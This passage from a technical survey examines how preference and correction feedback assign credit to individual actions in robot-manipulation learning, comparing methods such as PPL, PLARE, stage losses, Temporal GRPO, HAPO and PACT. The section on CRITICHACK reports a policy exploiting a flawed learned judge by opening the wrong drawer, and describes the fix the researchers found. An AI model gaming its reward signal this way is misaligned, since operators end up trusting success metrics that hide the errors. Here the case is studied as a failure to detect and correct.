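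Their plots offer some evidence about credit itself. On the box task, the unweighted reward model gave almost every step in a segment the same reward. Preference Transformer's rewards varied more but still differed substantially from the true rewards, which the demonstration-based rewards followed closely. This shows that the weights can help recover a task's true reward, at least when the demonstration comes from an expert trained on that reward. To find out whether the weights match human judgement, researchers would need to record where viewers look or ask them which moment decided their answer.

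### Judging an action by its usual consequences

Viewers know how a segment turned out, and this can make a risky action look better than it was. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a reward model that takes the next few steps into account:

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r\big(s_t,a_t\,|\,\text{next } m \text{ steps}\big)$$

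In most of the experiments, m was 5. The window ends where the segment ends, so the model doesn't use anything that happened after the clip the viewer saw.

To get a reward for the action alone, the method averages over the futures that could have followed it:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim f(\cdot|s,a)}\big[\hat r(s,a,z)\big]$$

Here z is a compact code for the next few steps, and f is a network that predicts how likely each code is. f is trained on a large set of unlabeled recordings. In practice, the method averages over 20 random draws of z.

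This helps with a risky grasp in the drawer task. Suppose grabbing the handle by its edge works only one time in ten, but the viewer preferred a segment in which it happened to work. The model might learn a reward of +2 for an edge grasp followed by success and −1 for one followed by a slip. The average reward for an edge grasp is then 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7, so the robot learns to avoid the edge despite its success in the preferred segment.

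Gao, Fang and colleagues tested this with a small gambling task. A risky action led to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state otherwise. A safe action always led to a neutral state and was better on average. The labelled data contained mostly lucky gambles. In 500 training runs, both their method and an ordinary reward model predicted every label correctly, but the ordinary model gave the risky action too much reward in almost half of the runs, while theirs consistently preferred the safe action. This is unusually clear evidence about credit because the ordinary model often assigned it wrongly despite predicting the labels perfectly.

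The results on larger tasks were mostly good. On four datasets of hopping and walking with human labels, the method averaged 90. In the same tests, an ordinary reward model averaged 78 and Preference Transformer averaged 81. On human recordings of a simulated hand turning a pen, the method scored 71, while those two models scored 14 and 11, and training on the true reward gave 79. But on a second pen dataset it scored 33, about the same as copying the preferred segments, which gave 31.

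Looking further ahead usually improved performance up to a point, after which performance fluctuated or fell, probably because long futures are hard to compress into a code. A five-step window also misses delayed consequences. In a 64-step segment, an awkward approach may spoil a grasp 20 steps later.

The method also assumes that the future will resemble the recordings. Suppose the recorded robot misses 80% of its grasps after a neat approach, and the approach earns +1 before a successful grasp and −1 before a miss. The approach's average reward is then −0.6, but it would be +0.8 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. The method would therefore discourage the neat approach because of the recorded robot's poor grasping, which is the mistake that credit assignment should avoid.

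### Recording which policy acted

Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), the method that Cho and colleagues introduced, addresses this problem by keeping track of which policy produced each segment. CPL scores an action by its optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which assumes that the robot will act perfectly from then on. PPL instead uses Q^π(s, a) − V\*(s), where π is the policy that actually produced the segment. Cho and colleagues prove that this equals

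$$\alpha\Big(\log\pi^*(a|s)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{l\ge1}\gamma^l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_l)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

The first term is CPL's score for the action. The second measures how far π departs from the optimal policy in the states that follow. If a clumsy robot approaches the handle neatly and then fumbles, its later departures can account for the low score, so the loss pushes less toward making the neat approach improbable.

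As in CPL, the policy being trained takes the place of π\*. Computing the second term exactly would require running the old policies again from every recorded step. Cho and colleagues instead average over the next L steps of the recorded segment:

$$S(\sigma)=\alpha\sum_t\Big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)-\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_{t+l})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_{t+l})\big)\Big]$$

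Here π_θ is the policy being trained. When L = 0, the formula is the same as CPL's. The KL term may also reduce noise. If both policies are Gaussian with the same fixed spread, the KL term depends only on the distance between their average actions, so random variation in the recorded actions does not affect this part of the score.

If nobody knows which policy produced a segment, PPL assumes a policy that would always take exactly the recorded actions. The KL term then adds more copies of the recorded actions' log-probabilities. If the look-ahead stops at the end of the segment, the multiplier on the action at step t is

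$$1+\frac{\min(t-1,\,L)}{L}$$

With L = 2, the swing, the grasp and the pull have multipliers of 1, 1.5 and 2. This version of PPL is therefore a direct loss with unequal step weights. But the weights depend only on an action's position, so a collision late in the segment would get twice the weight of a good action at the start.

On the recordings that Cho and colleagues made, PPL did much better than CPL. With one comparison per segment, it averaged 72% on recordings from policies of one skill level, 21 points above CPL and 3 above P-IQL. On the mixture of two skill levels, it averaged 66%, 26 points above CPL and 8 above P-IQL. On the original CPL recordings, however, PPL reached 63%, and Cho and colleagues' rerun of CPL reached 62%. PPL seems to be less sensitive to how researchers collect recordings, but it isn't always better.

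Another test compared known policies with assumed ones. Success fell only slightly with assumed policies when the recordings came from one skill level, but substantially when they came from two. This supports the idea that knowing a segment's source helps when the sources differ in skill.

In the result for one skill level, weights that depend only on position gave most of PPL's benefit, so that benefit probably didn't come from identifying good actions. When L is small compared with 64, nearly every multiplier is 2, which has almost the same effect as doubling α in CPL. Testing CPL with a larger α on these recordings would show how much of the gain came from this doubling.

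PPL's model of the viewer is also questionable. Someone who watches a two-second clip doesn't know what the same policy would usually do next. In the experiments, the labels came from an expert policy's value estimates, which fits CPL's assumption better than PPL's. The gains therefore probably come from the extra training signal in the policy labels rather than from modeling more accurately how the preference labels were produced. For recordings of human operators, there may be no policy to specify, in which case only the assumed version would be available.

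### Changing the goal afterwards

*Goal relabeling* changes the goal a recording is judged against. Hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method for tasks with rare rewards, treats a state the robot reached as if it had been the goal. If the hand reaches the drawer handle but the gripper closes on air, the failed attempt to open the drawer can be relabeled as a success at reaching the handle. A policy that takes the goal as an input can then learn the neat approach from it.

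None of the five methods above relabels goals, although Gao, Fang and colleagues mention the technique as related work. Relabeling is difficult to combine with comparisons because a preference applies only to the goal the viewer had in mind. Someone who prefers the clumsy segment because the drawer opened hasn't said which segment is better at reaching the handle. After changing the goal, an algorithm would have to discard the label or create a new one, for example by marking whichever segment reached the handle sooner as preferred.

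New labels of this kind could separate the approach from the grasp, since the neat approach would win one comparison and the successful grasp another. They would require no extra human effort, but they would reflect a program's definition of success. A viewer may also care about things that a goal state doesn't record, such as whether the arm hit the cabinet on the way.

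## Does finer-grained feedback solve the problem?

A single label for each pair of segments limits how much can be inferred about individual actions. Feedback can carry more information about where credit belongs if a machine labels far more pairs than people have time for, simple rules judge each stage of a task, or a person takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong. Finer feedback usually helps, and corrections have raised success rates on real robots by 20 percentage points or more, but any of these sources can still lead to the wrong actions being credited or blamed.

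### Ten thousand labels from a machine

In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the human viewer with Gemini, a model that takes in images and text. Their method, PLARE, sends Gemini the first, middle and last image of each segment and a short task description such as "to open the drawer". Gemini first describes and compares the two segments, and a second query turns its answer into a label. CPL then trains the policy on the labels. PLARE discards pairs that Gemini labels equal, which were 3% of pairs on the drawer task and 36% on the plate-sliding task.

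Gemini took about ten hours to label 10,000 comparisons, or 3.6 seconds each. A person could work at about the same speed but would need breaks and would have to be paid. The table shows how often Gemini's remaining labels matched the true ones on four Meta-World tasks, followed by success rates in percent.

| Task | Correct labels | Copying all recordings | PLARE | CPL with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
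| Drawer open | 70 | 61.5 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep into | 69 | 49.3 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Plate slide | 81 | 39.1 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Door open | 70 | 57.5 | 70.9 | 85.0 |

On average, PLARE achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over copying that true labels gave, which is a good result for labels that are wrong 20% to 30% of the time. If the errors were random, a label that is right with probability q would carry only 2q − 1 times the signal of a correct label, and a learner would need 1/(2q − 1)² times as many comparisons. At q = 0.7 it would need 6.25 times as many, so 10,000 labels from Gemini would be as informative as about 1,600 correct ones.

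The errors are probably not random. Gemini was about equally accurate on the drawer, sweeping and door tasks, but its errors lowered performance by 2 points on the drawer task, 18 on sweeping and 14 on the door task. Some of the drawer errors may be reasonable judgements. Hejna and colleagues tried four ways of calculating the true labels, which agreed on only 62% to 74% of drawer pairs, so Gemini may match the official labels about as well as another of these methods would.

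PLARE locates credit no more finely than a human comparison does, and it is coarser in one respect because it uses only three images per segment. In a 64-step segment, those images are about 32 steps apart. If the arm hit the cabinet and recovered between two of them, extra labels would not reveal the collision.

Luu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pick up a banana and to open a drawer, using 1,000 comparisons of segments from 100 attempts in which people controlled the arm. PLARE had the highest success rate of the methods they tried, but they ran only ten trials of each method.

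### When the judge rewards the wrong drawer

An automatic judge can also make the same mistake repeatedly, and training can then amplify it. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers. They trained its policy by reinforcement learning on scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot videos against an instruction. The share of attempts that opened the middle drawer rose by 10.2 points, from 17.2%, but the share that opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the same training used the simulator's own check of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

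Robometer passed the usual check beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures achieved very little, and those are easy to recognise. It scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

Training of this kind multiplies the probability of an outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score high enough to double relative to the other failures. Successes then rise from 17% to 26% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 21%, while the other failures become less common. An engineer who watches only the success rate sees steady improvement and misses the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

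The same behavior appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials per training method, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on true task completion. To correct this, Luo and colleagues had the simulator redraw each video with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Policies trained on scores for the redrawn videos opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of the real trials and succeeded about as often as before.

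These experiments used scores and reinforcement learning, while PLARE uses comparisons and fixed recordings. PLARE may be less vulnerable to this problem, because its policy can't practise opening the wrong drawer to get more reward. But if Gemini prefers a segment where the robot opens the wrong drawer to one where its hand fumbles, CPL will reinforce all 64 actions that led to the wrong drawer. An overall accuracy of 70% wouldn't show whether Gemini makes this kind of error. A better check would measure accuracy on pairs where one segment contains a specific, plausible mistake.

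### Judging each stage separately

Robot tasks often have natural stages, such as reaching for an object, grasping it, carrying it and putting it down. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses stages like these to help rank attempts, but its training loss compares whole attempts. The loss scores an attempt τ of T steps by how much more probable the policy makes its actions than a frozen reference policy does:

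$$q(\tau)=\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(\log\pi(a_t|s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)\big)$$

The predicted probability that τ⁺ beats τ⁻ is P = μ(β[q(τ⁺) − q(τ⁻)]), where μ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. Every action in an attempt has the same weight, β(1 − P)/T.

Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, divide the loss itself into stages. Their rules for cutting up an attempt use the positions of the hand and the objects. For example, reaching ends when the hand touches the object, and grasping ends when the object has risen above a small height. The loss then compares the two attempts stage by stage, and only where both have completed the stage before. With J stages, it is

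$$L=-\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\mu\big(\beta[\hat q_j^{+}-\hat q_j^{-}]\big),\qquad \hat q_j=q_j-\lambda\ell_j$$

Here q_j is the same average as before, taken over stage j alone. The *stage cost* ℓ_j measures how badly the robot carried out the stage. For a reaching stage, it is the average distance between the hand and the object.

An action in stage j has weight β(1 − P_j)/(J·T_j), where T_j is the length of the stage and P_j is the predicted probability for that stage. Suppose a 60-step attempt spends 30 steps reaching, 6 grasping, 18 carrying and 6 placing. Leaving aside the factors β(1 − P) and β(1 − P_j), each action has weight 1/60 under GRAPE's loss. Under the stage loss, each grasping action has weight 1/24 and each reaching action 1/120. The stage loss therefore shifts weight from actions in long stages to actions in short ones, which is sensible if the short stages are the hard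 ones. Each stage also has its own P_j, so training can stop changing the reach once the policy has learned it and continue to improve the grasp.

The stage costs are less convincing. Xu and colleagues want them to direct the updates towards stages where the two attempts differ most. In the published algorithm, however, each stage takes its label from the whole attempt, and the cost doesn't depend on the policy, so it affects the update only through P_j. A preferred stage with a lower cost than its rival has a higher P_j and therefore a smaller weight. Suppose the preferred attempt opens the drawer after a clumsy approach, and the cost gap, multiplied by βλ, is 1 against it for the approach and 1 in its favour for the grasp. When training begins, P_j is 0.27 for the approach and 0.73 for the grasp, so the loss reinforces the clumsy approach with a weight of 0.73 and the good grasp with a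 weight of 0.27. The effect is small if λ is small. Treating the lower-cost stage as the preferred one would remove this effect and credit the other attempt's neater approach.

In simulation, the stage loss still did better than GRAPE's in all four comparisons. The table gives average success rates in percent on two sets of four tasks. π0.5, like OpenVLA, is a vision-language-action model.

| Model and tasks | Before preference training | GRAPE's loss | Stage loss |
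|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 27.7 |

GRAPE's loss made π0.5 worse on both sets, and the stage loss made it slightly better. The largest gain was on one task, stacking a green block on a yellow one, where OpenVLA rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. That task accounts for two-thirds of OpenVLA's advantage on SimplerEnv. It depends on a precise grasp, and the share of attempts with a successful grasp rose from 53% to 78%. With 300 trials per task, most of the differences on ManiSkill3 are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

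Nobody had to label the stages, and 50 pairs of attempts per task were enough. But someone has to write the rules and cost functions for each type of task, and the rules depend on exact object positions, which a simulator provides but a real robot has to estimate from its cameras.

### Stage credit without comparisons

If a simulator can report stages and success, reinforcement learning can use that information and may not need preferences. On SimplerEnv, ordinary reinforcement learning starting from OpenVLA reached 92.5% after 600,000 steps of practice, compared with 51.6% for the stage-aware preference loss.

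The credit problem also arises in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs a group of attempts from the same starting state. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average result from the attempt's own and dividing by the standard deviation, then gives every action in the attempt that score. *Temporal GRPO* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this calculation separately for each stage, using only the attempts that entered that stage.

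Suppose eight attempts at the drawer all reach the handle, four of them grasp it, and two of those open the drawer. Ordinary GRPO gives each action in a successful attempt +1.73 and each action in a failed one −0.58. An attempt that grasped the handle well and then pulled at the wrong angle gets −0.58 for every action, including the grasp. Temporal GRPO skips the approach because all eight attempts completed it. It gives the attempt with the bad pull +1 for the grasp, since half of the attempts failed to grasp the handle, and −1 for the pull.

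On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the policy started at 38.3%. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 46.4% and Temporal GRPO to 75.8%. A third version, which added up the completed stages into one score per attempt and applied that score to all actions, reached 59.2%. It used the same information about stages as Temporal GRPO, so the 16.6-point gap between them came from assigning credit to the right stretch of actions.

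Zhou and colleagues also measured credit assignment more directly. On a set of long tasks, they selected groups of attempts that had completed the same early stages and then diverged. An update with ordinary GRPO made the policy worse at the early stages it had already mastered. With Temporal GRPO, the policy stayed about as good at those stages and improved most at the stage where the attempts had diverged.

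The stages limit what this method can teach. In the drawer example, a clumsy approach and a neat one both count as complete, so neither gets credit or blame. The method also assumes a fixed order of stages. If the gripper slips and the robot has to grasp again, the second grasp falls in the pulling stage. The stage detector also reads the simulator's internal state during training. Even with that access, success on the long tasks fell from 99.1% to 96.8% without the step that turns rough stage descriptions into ordered, checkable conditions.

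A misplaced boundary would similarly distort the stage preference loss. If the rule marks the start of a 6-step grasp 6 steps too early, half of the steps labeled as grasp are approach, and each true grasping action gets only half its proper weight.

### Taking over the controls

Corrections can assign credit more finely than feedback on stages, without people having to grade single actions. An operator watches the robot, takes over when it goes wrong, and steers it back.

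Xia and colleagues turn each takeover into labels for single actions. Their method, human-assisted action preference optimization (HAPO), marks the robot's last ten actions before the takeover as undesirable and the operator's actions as desirable. HAPO doesn't require preference pairs. Its loss raises the probability of desirable actions relative to a reference policy and lowers that of undesirable ones.

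HAPO also weights each action by physical error, which token probabilities measure poorly. Let w be the distance between the model's predicted action and the recorded one, divided by the sum of these distances in the training batch. The weights are

$$\lambda_{\text{desirable}}=1-e^{-\beta_D w},\qquad \lambda_{\text{undesirable}}=e^{-\beta_U w}$$

Suppose the exponent has size 2 at a distance of 20 millimetres and 0.5 at 5 millimetres. An operator's correction then has a weight of 0.86 if it is 20 millimetres from what the model would do, and 0.39 if it is 5 millimetres away. The robot's own bad movements get more weight when they are closer to what the model would do. A mistake the model would still nearly repeat, at 5 millimetres, has a weight of 0.61, while one it has already moved 20 millimetres away from has a weight of 0.14. Training therefore pushes less against a bad action as the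 model moves away from it, which should help against the runaway effect that DPO showed on the two-armed robot.

Xia and colleagues tested HAPO on four simulated tasks with 50 supervised attempts each. Average success rose from 40.5% to 48%. It reached 43.5% with the same kind of labels but no weighting by physical error, and 41.5% with GRAPE's whole-attempt loss. With only 50 trials per task, differences of this size could easily be luck.

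The results on a real arm are stronger. The task was to fit a square block onto a stick, and the operators supervised 20 attempts. The table shows how many of 20 trials succeeded in the original scene and in three altered ones.

| Scene | Before | Copying the corrections | GRAPE's loss | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Stick in new positions | 5 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| New tablecloth | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
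| Stick in a new colour | 5 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Total of 80 | 25 | 22 | 36 | 45 |

The improvement from 25 to 45 is too large to put down to chance. HAPO's lead over GRAPE's loss, 45 to 36, isn't.

### Finding the mistake before the takeover

The weak point of a takeover is that it comes late, because the operator has to notice the problem, decide to act and reach for the controls. The demonstrations for the real arm ran at 20 actions per second, so if the robot moves at the same rate, the ten actions HAPO marks as undesirable cover half a second. That may be little more than the operator's reaction time. If the robot took hold of the block at a bad angle two seconds before the takeover, all ten marked actions come after the mistake. HAPO also gives the robot's earlier actions the same label as an expert's, so it would count the bad grasp as desirable.

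Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to find where an attempt started to go wrong. Their method, PACT, is indirect because it trains a *critic*, a network that estimates Q-values. In ordinary reinforcement learning with takeovers, the reward for a success propagates back through the whole attempt, including the bad stretch that forced the operator to take over.

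PACT first trains a progress model on 20 demonstrations, using the fraction of elapsed time as the target. A bad stretch starts where predicted progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. It ends when progress rises for three steps in a row, or just before the takeover if it never recovers. The takeover then supplies a comparison at one state, between the operator's action and the action the policy would have taken. If the critic wrongly values the policy's action more, PACT subtracts part of the difference from the critic's targets throughout the bad stretch:

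$$\text{correction at step }t=e^{-3(t_r-t)/(t_r-t_a)}\,\max\big(Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})-Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\,0\big)$$

Here, s is the state at the takeover, and t_a and t_r are the first and last steps of the stretch. If the critic gives the policy's action 0.7 and the operator's 0.5, the correction is 0.2 at the last step, 0.04 in the middle and 0.01 at the first. Liu and colleagues made the correction smaller at early steps because those steps may have been harmless exploration. If the first step was the real mistake and the rest followed from it, most of the correction falls on the wrong steps.

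The takeovers also train the policy directly. PACT pulls the policy's average action towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. It uses distances instead of log-probabilities because the gradient of a log-probability grows without limit as the policy's random variation shrinks.

On five tasks with a real six-jointed arm, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, the takeover method it builds on. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, PACT succeeded 62.5% of the time and HIL-SERL 10%. After 30 minutes of training on the insertion task, the full method reached 90% success. It reached 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the direct training of the policy.

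Whether PACT finds the right steps is less certain. In the stretches it flagged, the robot's movement pointed 20 to 28 degrees further from the demonstrated direction than it did elsewhere, which suggests that many of those stretches were bad. But no one marked the mistakes by hand for comparison, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the progress model may fail on tasks with repeated or backward movements. The correction may also go too far. On the flagged stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated later reward by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. Some underestimation is appropriate, though, because that reward includes the effect of the operator's rescue.

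### Stretching one correction over the next few steps

Showing the operator what the robot is about to do avoids some of the delay. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a program that draws the path the robot would follow if it repeated its current action for ten steps, so the operator can step in before a mistake happens. The method assumes that the operator's action would also be better than the robot's in the next L predicted states, and it adds a comparison for each. Each comparison is between two single actions in the same state, so there is no credit to divide among steps.

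The assumption is less likely to hold as L grows. If the hand is drifting to the left of the drawer handle, moving right helps for the next few steps, but after twenty it may carry the hand past the handle. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall with one term that shrinks as the comparisons cover more of the states the robot will visit, and another that grows as the copied corrections become less accurate. In a driving simulator, L = 4 worked best.

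Five students supervised the driving. The policy completed 76% of its test drives after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of which the students steered. The best competing method reached 46% with 4,900 steered steps. A trained program, rather than a person, supervised the arm tasks. The method reached 80% on wiping a table and 51% on fitting a nut over a peg, compared with 58% and 35% for the same competitor.

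Much of the method's advantage came from training the robot away from its own rejected actions. In driving tests with a program as the expert, the full method reached 81%, while only copying the corrections in the predicted states reached 36%. A copied correction therefore seems more reliable as a contrast to the robot's action than as an example to imitate. All these tests were run in simulation, and the method assumes that the operator always knows the right correction and carries it out accurately.

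### What the feedback costs

The studies measure their gains against different baselines, so the gains below show how much each kind of feedback helped in its own setting but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Setting | What it needed for each task | Gain in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPO | real arm | 100 demonstrations, 20 supervised attempts | 20 over the starting policy |
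| PACT | real arm | 20 demonstrations, about an hour of supervised practice | 24.5 over HIL-SERL |
| PLARE | simulation | 10,000 machine labels | 18 over copying |
| Stage preference loss | simulation | 50 pairs, stage rules, object positions | 3 to 8 over GRAPE's loss |
| Temporal GRPO | simulation | stage rules, simulator state, extensive practice | 29 over ordinary GRPO |
| HAPO | simulation | 300 demonstrations, 50 supervised attempts | 7.5 over the starting policy |

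Training with PACT took 63 minutes per task on average, and operators controlled the arm for 19% to 47% of the steps, depending on the task. These figures imply roughly 24 minutes of steering per task, compared with about 40 for HIL-SERL. The operator also has to watch the arm for the rest of the training.

At four seconds per comparison, a person could label about 950 pairs of segments in those 63 minutes. CPL beat plain imitation with only 500 labels in tests by Taranovic and colleagues, but the tests were in simulation and the labels had no human errors. None of the correction studies tested comparisons collected in the same amount of time on the same robot.

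Corrections also need a trained operator beside a working robot, and their value depends on the operator's skill. The students in the driving study had to complete ten successful runs in a row before they could begin. In contrast, anyone with a screen can compare recorded segments at any time, and several people can share the work.
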